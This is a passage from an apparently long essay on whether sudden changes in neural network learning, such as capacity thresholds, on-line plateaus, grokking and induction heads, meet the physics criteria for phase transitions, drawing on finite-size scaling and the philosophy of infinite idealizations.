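Its share rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of about $14.5/N$. This range is 0.145 for 100 weights and 0.00145 for 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in size narrows the transition a hundredfold rather than tenfold. The transition in the block of locked spins, whose magnetization is $\tanh(Nh)$, also narrows as $1/N$. These figures assume that training lasts long enough to cross the barrier between the valleys.

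Differences between training sets can widen such a transition considerably. When noise is very strong, each example has so little effect that all training sets are nearly equivalent. With less noise, the training error of the imperfect students depends noticeably on which examples were drawn. This error is a sum over $\alpha N$ random examples, so it typically varies by an amount proportional to $\sqrt N$, or $1/\sqrt N$ per weight. This variation moves the point at which the two valleys are equally deep by a distance of order $1/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 weights, a network trained on one set may switch within a range of order 0.001, while the switching points for different sets are spread over a range of order 0.01. A learning curve averaged over many training sets can therefore look much smoother than the curve for any one of them.

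### Simulations of the 1990s

The corner in Biehl and Mietzner's simulation of principal component analysis is rounded partly because the measured overlap is never quite zero. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. Seung and colleagues also supplemented their theory of discontinuous learning with a numerical study of several single-layer perceptrons.

Two-valued weights restrict simulations to much smaller sizes. To avoid relying on a training algorithm, which may fail to find a solution that exists, Nadler and Fink checked every possible setting of the weights. They did this for networks of up to 30 weights (about a billion settings), using around a thousand random sets of labels for each data point. For the single perceptron, the curves steepened, crossed near 0.8 labels per weight and collapsed onto one curve. The best fit was $\alpha_c=0.796\pm0.010$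 with $\nu\approx1.7$. The replica method had given 0.833, and Nadler and Fink suggested that this calculation was inadequate.

Schröder and Urbanczik, in *Comment on "Finite size scaling in Neural Networks"*, thought the networks were too small. They used a faster search that discards whole groups of weight settings at once, and ran at least 30,000 trials per data point. At 0.81 labels per weight, the chance of storage was 0.6660 for 21 weights and 0.6696 for 42. The rise is less than two standard errors, but the chance should have been falling towards zero if the threshold were at 0.796. At 0.8 labels per weight, the chance did not change in a consistent direction as the network grew, which finite-size scaling cannot describe. Later work continues to give the threshold as about 0.83, so evidently small networks can show a good collapse even when the threshold used is wrong.

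Nadler and Fink's data also show that the halfway point of a finite curve is a poor guide to the threshold. The single perceptron with two-valued weights still had a 70 per cent chance of storage where the curves crossed. The curves for a parity machine with five hidden units crossed at 0.98 labels per weight, where the chance of storage was 7 per cent. Most of the fall in that machine's curve comes before the threshold of the infinite system.

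### How to tell a transition from a crossover

Ising's line of spins has no transition at any size, so it is a useful test of these methods. Take the line closed into a ring, with the coupling energy again twice the temperature. The slope of magnetization against field at zero field, relative to that of a single spin, is 9.9 for ten spins, 19 for twenty and 52 for a hundred, and it levels off at about 55. Measurements of only the two smallest rings would suggest that the slope grows in proportion to size, as it does at a first-order transition. Steepening with size is therefore necessary for a transition, but it is weak evidence of one until the sizes are large enough for a crossover to level off.

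Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, arrange the standard tests as a sequence in which each step can fail, and apply it to networks that learn modular arithmetic. After checking that the curves sharpen, they look for a common crossing point. Plotting the order parameter itself is often no use for this. At a continuous transition its typical size at the critical point shrinks as the system grows, so the curves need not meet there. Physicists use a ratio in which the overall size cancels, the Binder cumulant:

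$$U=1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\,\langle m^2\rangle^2}.$$

Here $m$ is the order parameter, and the angle brackets denote an average over many measurements. If $m$ varies around zero in a bell curve, as in a disordered magnet, $\langle m^4\rangle$ is three times $\langle m^2\rangle^2$ and $U$ is zero. If $m$ is always close to one of two opposite values, as in a magnetized block, $U$ is 2/3. In larger systems, $U$ is closer to zero on the disordered side and closer to 2/3 on the ordered side, so the curves of $U$ against the control parameter for different sizes cross. At a continuous transition, the crossings settle at the critical point, where the distribution of $m$ has the same shape for all large sizes. In a crossover, no crossing settles at one value of the control parameter. An order parameter that is always positive lacks the symmetry behind the value 2/3, but Bi and colleagues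 argue that the crossing test still works.

The next test measures fluctuations using the susceptibility, which is the variance of the order parameter multiplied by the system's size. For a magnet in equilibrium, this equals the slope of magnetization against field, so the figures for the ring are also its susceptibilities. At a first-order transition, the peak of the susceptibility grows in proportion to $N$, because the order parameter keeps switching between two values a fixed distance apart. At a typical continuous transition, the peak grows as a smaller power of $N$, and at a crossover it levels off. Bi and colleagues compare a power law with a curve that levels off, giving each two free parameters so that neither fits better merely by being more flexible. A neural network has no external field in this sense, so they measure the variance across runs that start from different random weights.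 They treat the result as a working measure of fluctuation, not a true thermodynamic response.

Two peaks in the distribution of the order parameter $m$ are a sign that a transition is first-order. *Representation-Dependent Machine Learning of the Isotropic-Nematic Transition in the Lebwohl-Lasher Model* (2026) gives an example from a model of liquid crystals, whose rod-shaped molecules line up when cooled. Near the transition, one peak belongs to the weakly aligned phase and the other to the nearly random one. The peaks sharpen as the side of the simulated lattice increases from 50 to 80 molecules. The Binder cumulant $U$ may also become strongly negative. For example, $U$ is about −2.3 if $m$ is close to zero nine times out of ten and a fixed large value otherwise.

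Researchers now use several of these tests on model neural networks. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) examines whether the loss of recall in an associative memory is a true transition or a result of finite size. It concludes that the transition is real because recall falls more steeply as neurons are added, and because the curves of a related measure for different network sizes cross at nearly the same load.

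The threshold may also move as the network grows. *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) varies the strength of the network's input and finds that the transition occurs at weaker inputs in larger networks. Its location shrinks as $N^{-b}$ and its steepest slope grows as $N^{a}$. Multiplying the input strength by $N^{b}$ keeps the threshold in place but stretches the horizontal axis, so the rescaled slope grows only as $N^{a-b}$. If $a$ and $b$ were equal, the threshold's movement towards zero would explain the apparent sharpening. The paper finds that $a$ is larger, so the transition may become discontinuous as $N$ goes to infinity.

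### Can a finite system have a phase transition at all?

All these tests infer the behaviour of an infinite system, and no infinite network exists. Philosophers of physics have argued over the same difficulty in ordinary matter. Callender (2001), in *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously*, set out four statements that seem true but cannot all be:

1. Real systems consist of finitely many particles.
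2. Real systems undergo phase transitions.
3. A phase transition occurs when the partition function has a singularity.
4. The partition function of a finite system has no singularity.

Callender argues that people take the concepts of thermodynamics too literally, including its definition of a phase transition. Thermodynamics describes boiling as a discontinuity, but that doesn't mean anything in the kettle is strictly discontinuous. His view amounts to giving up the third statement as a definition of phase transitions in real systems.

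Robert Batterman disagreed, arguing that the infinite limit is indispensable because thermodynamics does not reduce to the statistical mechanics of finite systems at a phase transition. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, quotes him as writing in 2005 that "real systems exhibit physical discontinuities" and in 2010 that "no de-idealizing story is possible even in principle". Taken literally, the 2005 claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that water consists of finitely many molecules. Batterman later granted that he had spoken "rather sloppily" of real singularities. He now prefers to describe a genuine qualitative change in the system at a given scale, and says that the water in a tea kettle has finitely many molecules.

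Butterfield considers taking the infinity literally, since a finite number of molecules might leave out something relevant with infinitely many degrees of freedom, such as the electromagnetic field. He calls the idea reasonable but notes good evidence that the field plays no part in phase transitions. His own answer uses a function $g_N(x)$ that equals −1 for $x$ below $-1/N$ and +1 for $x$ above $1/N$, with a straight line joining the two. The function is continuous for every finite $N$, but its limit jumps at zero. This looks mysterious to someone who asks only whether the function is continuous, but not to someone who looks at its values, which for $N=1{,}000$ differ from the limit only where $x$ is within 0.001 of zero.

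Butterfield concludes that the infinite-size limit is justified because it is mathematically convenient and gives predictions as accurate as required. The strict singularity exists only in the mathematics of the infinite system. Finite systems show a weaker but still striking form of the same behaviour, a very steep change, and Butterfield holds that this weaker form is physically real.

Kadanoff insists on the strict definition more firmly than Butterfield does, and in *Theories of Matter* he calls the need for an infinite system the "extended singularity theorem". But the two describe finite systems in the same way. Kadanoff imagines two observers of a large magnet. The casual observer thinks the magnetization has flipped suddenly, while the astute one sees on closer inspection that it rises very steeply, and concludes that only an infinite magnet would jump.

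Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, accept Kadanoff's argument but note that it is not a rigorous theorem, because its assumptions hold widely but not always. They illustrate the approach to the limit with Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee's 1952 theory, which lets the control parameter take complex values, although experiments can only set real ones. The free energy, $-T\ln Z$, can be singular only where the partition function $Z$ is zero. In a finite system, all these zeros lie off the real line.

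For $N$ spins locked together in a field $h$, $Z=e^{Nh}+e^{-Nh}$, and the zeros of $Z$ nearest the real line are at $h=\pm i\pi/2N$. Their distance from the line is about 0.016 for a hundred spins and 0.00016 for ten thousand, and it goes to zero as $N$ goes to infinity. In Ising's ring, with the coupling at twice the temperature, the zeros never come closer to the real line than 0.018, however many spins there are. No finite system has a zero on the real line, but a transition and a crossover still differ in how the zeros move as the system grows.

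The philosopher Paul Mainwood proposed a definition that uses this difference, and Butterfield and Bouatta endorse it. A finite system undergoes a phase transition if the free energy of the corresponding infinite system has a singularity. By this definition, water boiling in a kettle undergoes a phase transition even though the amount of water is finite. One can also require the finite system to be large enough, or its response steep enough, to exclude cases such as four spins in a square. The boundary is then vague, as it is for the ordinary word "boil".

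In *Infinite Idealizations*, John Norton distinguishes idealizations from approximations. An idealization is a second system, real or imagined, whose properties describe the actual one inexactly, while an approximation is just the inexact description. One can always discard the second system and keep the description. The threshold of 1.249 examples per weight is exact for an infinite perceptron with two-valued weights, but it can serve as an approximation for one with 10,000 weights without any claim that infinite perceptrons exist. The philosopher James Fraser says that Butterfield, Norton, Callender and Tarun Menon agree that the limit succeeds because of features that infinite systems share with large finite ones. Others hold that some structures found only in the infinite system are essential to the explanation.

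Transitions can also be defined without taking the limit of infinite size, and Menon and Callender discuss recent attempts to do so in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*. Gross and Kenney describe one approach, microcanonical thermodynamics, which applies even to small systems. It drops the usual requirement that entropy be a concave function of energy, one whose slope always decreases as energy increases. A range of energies over which the slope increases then marks a first-order transition. The perceptron with two-valued weights has such a range at errors below about 19 per cent, and the range is visible in a network of only 100 weights. In that network, entropy per weight rises by 0.72 per unit of error between zero and one wrong weights, and by 1.84 per unit of error between three and four.

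A neural network's finite size does not by itself rule out a phase transition. If a transition required an actual singularity, no physical system could undergo one, including water. The rounding is also small in networks of modern size. In a perceptron with a billion weights, the chance of storing random labels would fall from 90 to 10 per cent as the ratio of examples to weights rose by about 0.0001.

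Mainwood's definition requires that the finite system have a corresponding infinite one. For water, there is little doubt that this is more water at the same temperature and pressure, but a network can grow in more than one way. A perceptron with 1,000 two-valued weights and 1,249 examples belongs to a sequence of ever larger perceptrons with the same number of examples per weight, and the limit of that sequence has a transition at 1.249 examples per weight. The same perceptron also belongs to a sequence in which the number of examples stays at 1,249 while the number of weights, $N$, grows. The number of examples per weight then falls to zero, and 1,249 examples are too few to reach the threshold of $1.249N$.

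## Is a sudden improvement during training a phase transition?

The thresholds calculated so far lie on learning curves, which plot performance against the amount of training data. Many sudden improvements in modern networks lie instead on training curves, where the score jumps after some number of steps on the same data. Training time is not the kind of control parameter physicists use, because it can't be held fixed while the network settles. An experimenter can hold a magnet at 500 °C until it settles, measure it, and repeat the measurement at 510 °C. A network settles only by taking more training steps, which changes the training time.

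Researchers have explained sudden improvements during training both with and without phase transitions. The first kind of explanation can be illustrated with clean water at −5 °C, which may stay liquid for an hour and then freeze in seconds. The phase transition is at 0 °C, and the hour is only how long that sample of water took to freeze. The second kind can be illustrated with a pencil balanced on its tip, which seems to stand still for a moment and then falls over without any phase transition.

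### Plateaus in on-line learning

In on-line learning, a network sees each example only once and adjusts its weights after each one. Saad and Solla solved this kind of training for two-layer networks in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*. They used the solution to study how the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, controls the course of learning. The solution allows any number of hidden units in the student and teacher networks, and it becomes exact as the number of inputs grows, according to *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*.

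Kinzel describes an example in which student and teacher have three hidden units each. The units give graded outputs instead of yes-or-no votes, and the network adds them up. This design is called a soft committee machine. Training changes fifteen overlaps, nine between student and teacher units and six among the student's own units. One example changes each overlap only by an amount of order $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of inputs, so in a large network the random effects of individual examples average out and the overlaps follow a set of differential equations. Time in these equations is $\alpha$, the number of examples seen so far divided by $N$.

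The error falls quickly at first, then hardly changes for a long time, and then drops to a low value. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) recounts that Saad and Solla had found the same long plateau. The plateau comes from a fixed point, a set of overlaps that the equations leave unchanged. There, each student unit resembles all the teacher units equally, so the student has learned their average but none of its units has specialized. The fixed point attracts the overlaps from almost every direction but repels them weakly in one or a few, so the network approaches it quickly and leaves slowly.

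A simplified equation shows why this is not a phase transition. Let $\delta$ measure specialization, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Close to the fixed point $\delta$ grows in proportion to itself, and the growth has to stop at 1. The simplest equation with both properties is

$$\frac{d\delta}{d\alpha}=c\,\delta\,(1-\delta),$$

where $c$ is the strength of the repulsion. Random starting weights give a specialization of about $1/\sqrt N$, since two random directions typically overlap by that much. With 10,000 inputs, $\delta$ starts at 0.01 and reaches one half at $\alpha=4.6/c$. With 100 million inputs it starts at 0.0001 and reaches one half at $\alpha=9.2/c$. In both cases it rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of $4.4/c$. The larger network stays on the plateau longer, but its escape is no steeper.

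The plateau lengthens with $N$, but only because larger networks start closer to the fixed point. The escape does not lengthen, so it turns into a step as $N$ grows if $\alpha$ is divided by $\ln N$. If every network starts at $\delta=0.01$, the curves for all sizes coincide. The position of the drop depends on the starting weights, unlike that of an equilibrium transition.

Soft committee machines have true phase transitions when training runs to equilibrium on a fixed set of examples. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* minimizes the free energy for strong training noise, using the number of examples per weight, scaled by the noise, as the control parameter. With two hidden units, specialization is zero up to a critical value and then grows continuously as the square root of the distance above it, and the learning curve has a kink. With three or more units, the transition is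 first-order. The order of the transition may depend on the design and the approximation. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) obtains a continuous transition near $\alpha=2\pi$ for large machines, and beyond that point its learning curves for ten and for a million hidden units coincide. In on-line learning $\alpha$ also counts examples, so the curves can look alike, but there the error drops once the student has left the fixed point, whereas in equilibrium it drops when the data favour specialization.

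The length of a plateau also depends on the student. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) gives the student more hidden units than the teacher and finds that the plateau lengthens in proportion to the number of hidden units in the student, while its height stays the same. Changing the learning rate can also change the dynamics abruptly. Kinzel's example has at least ten fixed points at a learning rate of 1, and some of them split, appear or vanish as the rate changes. For a single unit with the ReLU activation, *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques* (2019) finds that the optimal solution becomes unstable above a critical learning rate. An experimenter can set the learning rate and hold it fixed, so it can serve as a control parameter, unlike time.

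A plateau does not require a barrier or a symmetry among hidden units either. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) reviews several explanations for plateaus and includes kernel ridge regression, which has no hidden units. This method adjusts the coefficients of a fixed set of functions, and its training error has a single valley. In high dimension, its error still alternates between plateaus and sudden drops because it learns simple parts of the target much faster than complicated ones.

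### Grokking

In on-line learning, every example is new, so there is no gap between performance on old examples and performance on new ones. Grokking, the long delay between memorizing the training examples and succeeding on new ones, depends on that gap.

Power, Burda and colleagues reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022), using small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Their tasks included modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. With 97 hours on the clock, 60 plus 50 is 13. The full addition table has $97^2=9{,}409$ entries, and the network trains on some of them and has to fill in the rest. In the best-known run, the network trained on half of a division table. It got nearly all the training entries right within about a thousand steps, but needed close to a million to get the half it hadn't trained on right.

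Sudden improvement can also occur in tasks other than arithmetic. In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) trained an ordinary network with four hidden layers to sort pictures of an 8-by-8 magnet into four classes by energy. (The magnet only supplies the pictures and is not a model of the network.) Once the network had memorized its 4,000 training pictures, its accuracy on new pictures stayed near 55 per cent, then rose to about 83 per cent between 10,000 and 17,000 passes through the data. Over the same period many weights shrank to nearly zero, especially in the last layers, and they attribute the improvement to this thinning of the network.

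The delay in their network's grokking depends heavily on the training settings, not only on the task. They started the weights at seven times the usual size and applied weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With the usual starting size the delay disappeared, and without weight decay the network never improved on new pictures. Randomly switching off 4 per cent of the units during training also removed the delay.

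### Four explanations

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel give the most literal account of sudden improvement as a phase transition in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2024). Their theory describes the weights of two-layer networks after long, noisy training on modular addition or a cubic polynomial. Before the transition, the hidden units' weights follow a bell curve centred on zero. After it, some units have learned features of the teacher and the rest have not, much as part of a liquid turns to vapour at the boiling point. Like the theories of committee machines, this is an equilibrium theory, and its transition occurs as conditions such as the amount of data change. Explaining a delay over training time requires the further assumption that the network stays for a while in a state that is no longer the best one.

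Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) address this second part in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They study a network with three layers, 170 weights and no activation functions, so its output is a linear function of its input. The network has two features to learn, and training penalizes large weights. A learned feature's strength is the product of its strengths in the three layers, so for a feature of strength $s$, each layer contributes about $s^{1/3}$ and the penalty on the squared weights grows as $s^{2/3}$. The error falls only in proportion to $s$. When $s$ is close to zero, the penalty rises faster than the error falls, so the state in which the network has not learned the feature is a local minimum of error plus penalty, even when learning the feature would lower that total.

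Random noise can lift the network out of that valley. Standard training computes each step from a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. The noise acts like a temperature $T$ proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The average escape time $\tau$ should then follow the law that chemists use for reaction rates,

$$\ln\tau=\ln\tau_0+\frac{\Delta E}{T},$$

where $\Delta E$ is the height of the barrier. The delay is extremely sensitive to $T$. If the barrier multiplies the escape time by 100, halving the learning rate makes the factor 10,000.

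From random starting weights, the network learned both features in about ten passes through the data. Ersoy and Wiesner then started it from weights trained under a stronger penalty, with only one feature learned. It stayed in that state for about 5,500 passes and then abruptly learned the other feature. When it started with no features, it took more than 10,000 passes to learn both, in two stages. With only 25 training samples, the network also showed typical grokking, as the error on new cases stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 passes and then fell close to it. When they varied the learning rate over a tenfold range, the logarithm of the escape time rose almost exactly linearly with $1/T$.

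The experiment shows that a barrier can cause a delay like that of grokking, but not that ordinary networks start behind one, because the trap was deliberate and random starting weights avoided it. The batch size stayed at 64 in the test of the escape law, so the prediction that a larger batch lengthens the delay is untested. The barrier's height is also uncertain. The escape times imply a height of 0.15, about fifty times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculate along the easiest path, and they attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move. Their printed formulas for the penalty also differ by a factor of three, and at the penalty strength given in the text, they give different answers about which state is better.

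There is also evidence against a barrier. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025), Zhang, Shang and colleagues compare memorization to cooling a liquid so fast that it solidifies into a disordered glass, which then slowly moves towards a better arrangement. They estimated how many settings of a transformer's weights give each combination of training loss and accuracy on new cases. They found no entropy barrier between memorizing and generalizing, as Ersoy and Wiesner acknowledge, contrary to what Rubin and colleagues propose. A glass also changes slowly for a long time, but this slow period does not end with a single rare event.

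Nanda, Chan and colleagues looked inside the network instead. For *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) they trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out how it computes its answers. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds the angles with the textbook formulas for sines and cosines, and scores each possible answer $c$ for the sum of $a$ and $b$ by

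$$\sum_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right),$$

where $k$ runs over a handful of frequencies. For the right answer every cosine is 1. With $k=1$ alone, an answer that is off by one would still score 0.998, but at other frequencies it scores much lower, so the sum singles out the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, so they could measure how far it had developed at each step, for example by testing the network with only the important frequencies left in. It began to develop soon after memorization and grew gradually while accuracy on new cases stayed flat. Weight decay favoured the mechanism because it fits the data with smaller weights than memorization does. Accuracy rose late, as the network lost the memorized answers that had been interfering.

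These accounts are partly compatible. A mechanism would be expected to grow gradually on a plateau without a barrier, and it could still be one that becomes favourable at a definite amount of data. But if a barrier causes the delay, the internal measure should stay flat until a rare event, whose timing varies widely between otherwise identical runs. If the mechanism grows steadily, its strength at an early step should predict when accuracy will rise. The evidence from modular addition favours steady growth, though it comes from one small network.

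### A finite-size test of grokking

A transition may still exist in some variable other than time. Bi and colleagues tested for one with the finite-size methods described earlier. They trained transformers on addition modulo $p$ for various primes $p$ and treated $p$ as the size of the system. The control parameter was $f$, the fraction of the addition table's $p^2$ entries used for training.

Their order parameter describes the network's internal state. The network represents each pair of inputs by 128 numbers just before its output layer, so a collection of pairs forms a cloud of points in 128 dimensions. Using only pairs outside the training set, Bi and colleagues measured how the variance of this cloud is distributed over its principal directions and calculated

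$$m=\ln\frac{\text{variance along the five largest directions}}{\text{variance along all the others}}.$$

If the five largest directions account for half the variance, $m$ is 0, and if they account for 99 per cent, $m$ is 4.6. A network that computes with a few frequencies should have a high $m$. Using three directions instead of five gave consistent results, but using ten weakened the contrast.

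Each combination of $p$ and $f$ had 50 runs, which differed in their random seeds but shared the same training entries. The transformer and its training settings were always the same, with up to 40,000 steps. A broad first sweep covered many primes, and a second covered larger ones near the suspected transition:

| | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
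| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Crossing of the Binder curves | $f\approx0.390$ | $f\approx0.418$ |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Preference for a power law over a crossover (ΔAIC) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder value, extrapolated to infinite $p$ | $0.001\pm0.157$ | $-0.67\pm0.11$ |

The order parameter rose more steeply with $f$ for larger primes. The Binder cumulant curves for different primes crossed near a common fraction, which did not drift significantly within either sweep. A susceptibility peak that grows as a power of $p$ scored better than one that levels off on the AIC, a standard measure for comparing fits. If each prime supplies one data point, the squared error of the levelling-off curve is 2.4 times that of the power law in the first sweep and 16 times in the second. Bi and colleagues tested subtraction and multiplication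 only in the broad sweep. The results were similar, but the crossings were at larger fractions.

Bi and colleagues leave the order of the transition unresolved. The Binder cumulant had a negative minimum for the two largest primes, which points to a first-order transition, but the 50 values of $m$ at a given setting formed one peak, not the two expected at a first-order transition. The cumulant depends on fourth powers, so a few unusual runs can dominate it. If 49 runs had $m=1$ and one had $m=5$, the cumulant would be −1.05.

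They averaged $m$ over the last stretch of each run and compared runs with different amounts of data, so their result concerns the end of training. A shared crossing means that networks trained on more than about 40 per cent of the table end up in a different state from networks trained on less. It doesn't show whether the delayed jump in any single run involves a barrier, a glass or a slowly growing mechanism.

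Even this reading is uncertain, because the boundary could partly reflect the limit on training steps. Grokking takes longer when the training set is smaller, so some runs below the boundary might have succeeded with more steps. The larger tasks also got fewer passes through their data. At a batch size of 512 and a training fraction of 0.4, 40,000 steps amount to about 18,000 passes for $p=53$ but only about 325 for $p=397$. Repeating the sweep with ten times as many steps would show whether the boundary moves.

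Bi and colleagues enlarge the task and keep the network fixed, whereas the classical calculations enlarge both together. A transformer of this design has roughly 400,000 to 500,000 weights. At a training fraction of 0.4, it trains on 1,124 examples for the smallest prime and about 63,000 for the largest, so the number of examples per weight rises about 46-fold. They argue that changing the width or depth would mean comparing different kinds of model, while increasing $p$ enlarges the task within a single family. They concede that the network's capacity could become the bottleneck at much larger $p$. The sequence of systems is therefore not guaranteed to have the limit that the method is meant to infer.

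The case against a crossover compares the power law with only one alternative, a curve proportional to $1-e^{-bp}$, whose growth slows from the start. If the true peak first grows at an increasing rate and levels off only beyond $p=397$, the power law will still fit better than this curve. The peak may also grow for a simpler reason. The order parameter has no upper limit, and as $p$ increases, its values get larger and its rise gets steeper. If the gap between successful and unsuccessful runs widens, the variance grows even when the same share of runs succeeds.

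The crossing moved by 0.028 between the sweeps, more than the spread within the second sweep. The first sweep had no fractions between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50, so interpolation may explain the shift. The estimate also depends on which crossings are used, since an appendix gives 0.411 for addition in the first sweep. A boundary near 0.4 is a fair summary, but the data do not show that it stays fixed to within a few hundredths. The study still goes further than the others discussed here because it specifies which results would have counted against a transition.

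### A claimed "dimensional" transition

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) makes a stronger claim on much weaker evidence. At each training step, Wang places all the weights on an artificial random network of links. If a weight's gradient (the adjustment training would make to it) is among the largest 10 per cent, part of it spills over to linked weights, which may spill over in turn. The size of the largest such avalanche grows as $N^D$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ rises from 0.90 before the network learns the task to 1.20 afterwards. From the smallest network (81 weights) to the largest (2,001), the largest avalanche therefore grows about 18-fold before learning and 47-fold after it.

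The task was exclusive-or, which has two binary inputs and so only four possible examples. The network was trained and tested on the same four, so it could not show grokking in the usual sense of delayed success on new cases. Wang says this setup isolates the gradients from other effects, and refers to a companion study, submitted but not yet published, for modular addition and for controls in which the avalanches do not alter training.

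The method would also give a value of $D$ near 1 without any critical behaviour, because the threshold always selects a tenth of the weights, which makes the number of starting points proportional to $N$. The departures from 1 suggest that gradients become more correlated across the network as it learns. They do not establish a phase transition, since $D$ changes gradually and no quantity in a single network sharpens as the network grows.

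### Language models during training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues describe a "phase change" in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head is a part of an attention layer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If "Kadanoff" has once followed "Leo", the head predicts "Kadanoff" after the next "Leo". Models with at least two layers formed induction heads between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, these models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text, and their loss curves showed a small bump. Models with one layer, which normally cannot form induction heads, showed no such change. When the architecture was altered to make the heads easier to form, the change came earlier.

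This is good evidence that a specific mechanism causes the improvement. How strongly a head attends to earlier occurrences can also serve as an order parameter, because one can measure it without using the model's score. But Olsson and colleagues did not test whether the change steepens with model size around a fixed point.

Induction heads may form abruptly for the same reason that on-line learning has plateaus. An induction head is useful only together with a head in an earlier layer that adds to each token a record of the previous token. If the two heads have strengths $u$ and $v$ and the gain is proportional to $uv$, then $u$ grows at a rate proportional to $v$, and $v$ at a rate proportional to $u$. Both therefore grow exponentially from near zero, which looks on a graph like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise, even without a barrier.

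Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition in a model with 3.6 million weights, trained one character at a time on about a million characters of Shakespeare. At intervals during training, they had the model write text and counted the words that occur in Shakespeare ("correct") and those that do not ("incorrect"). The number of different incorrect words peaked around step 250 and then collapsed, though the loss curve showed nothing unusual. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, as fragments such as "y" and "yo" gave way to "you".

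Hong and Hong's main order parameter is the dispersion, the variance of a count divided by its mean. They cut the text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. The dispersion is close to 1 for rare, independent events. During training, it fell below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect ones. They interpret this as a change from random to structured use.

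The same pattern appears if each word is correct with probability $q$, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window then has a dispersion of $1-q$, and the number of incorrect words has a dispersion of $q$. As $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the dispersion of correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and that of incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The overall reversal therefore requires only that the model write more correct words. A brief return of the dispersion of correct words towards 1 near the transition may need another explanation, such as clustered errors. Hong and Hong also argue that several measures changed at once, but all of them describe the same generated text.

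The study used one model size, one collection of text and five runs. Its results show a fairly quick change from fragments to words. Hong and Hong say that finite-size scaling would be needed to distinguish critical behaviour from a simple threshold, and they leave it to future work.

### How the cases measure up to the four criteria

| Case | Size that can grow | Control parameter independent of size | Order parameter other than the score | Steepens around a fixed point |
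|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau in on-line learning | yes | no: the drop comes later in larger networks | yes: specialization | no |
| Grokking, Bi and colleagues | only the task grows | yes: training fraction | yes: concentration of variance | apparently, for primes up to 397 |
| Trapped linear network, Ersoy and Wiesner | not varied | yes: penalty on large weights | yes: strength of the features | not tested |
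| Gradient avalanches, Wang | yes | no: larger and smaller networks learn at different steps | no: $D$ exists only across sizes | not tested |
| Induction heads | yes | unclear: tokens seen so far | yes: attention to earlier occurrences | not tested |
| Words in a small model, Hong and Hong | not varied | unclear: training step | partly: statistics of the output | not tested |

The best candidates for a phase transition have a control parameter other than time. In the trapped linear network, the lowest point of the training loss jumps when the penalty on large weights passes a specific value. This can happen even in a small system, because the lowest point of a function of one variable can also jump. Training noise blurs the jump, and Ersoy and Wiesner did not examine whether the blur shrinks in larger networks.

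### Transitions in data and transitions in time

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives names to this distinction. It deals with models in which many different weight settings produce the same function, as they do in neural networks. For $n$ examples and a fixed network, the free energy of a group of similar solutions is approximately

$$F=nL+\lambda\ln n,$$

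where $L$ is the average loss per example and $\lambda$ measures the complexity of the solutions. With few examples the second term favours simple solutions even if they are less accurate. With many, the first term favours accurate ones. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a $\lambda$ higher by 2. It then takes over at about 1,460 examples.

Chen, Lau and colleagues, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), call this kind of change a Bayesian transition because it concerns which weights are most probable given the data. A dynamical transition is a sudden move from one type of solution to another during training. They studied a small network that has to represent several features in two dimensions. Its solutions form polygons, and training moved in sudden steps from one polygon to another. Chen and colleagues suggest that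 every dynamical transition has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same types of solution, and their toy model supports this. The number of training steps at which the dynamical transition occurs need not be related to the number of examples at which the Bayesian one does.

Even the Bayesian transition is gradual in a network of fixed size. In the example, the probability of the accurate solution rises from 10 to 90 per cent over about 500 training examples, a third of the number at which the change occurs. For a given difference in $\lambda$, this fraction shrinks only in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples. The transition becomes sharp only if the difference in $\lambda$ grows with the network, which can happen when one solution requires more and more weights to take particular values.

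## Do the jumps of language models with scale meet the physicists' criteria?

Most talk of phase transitions in language models is about finished models of different sizes. Developers often train a family of models with the same design, ranging from millions of weights to hundreds of billions. On some tasks, only the largest models do better than guessing, and Wei and colleagues called these cases phase transitions.

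### The evidence of 2022

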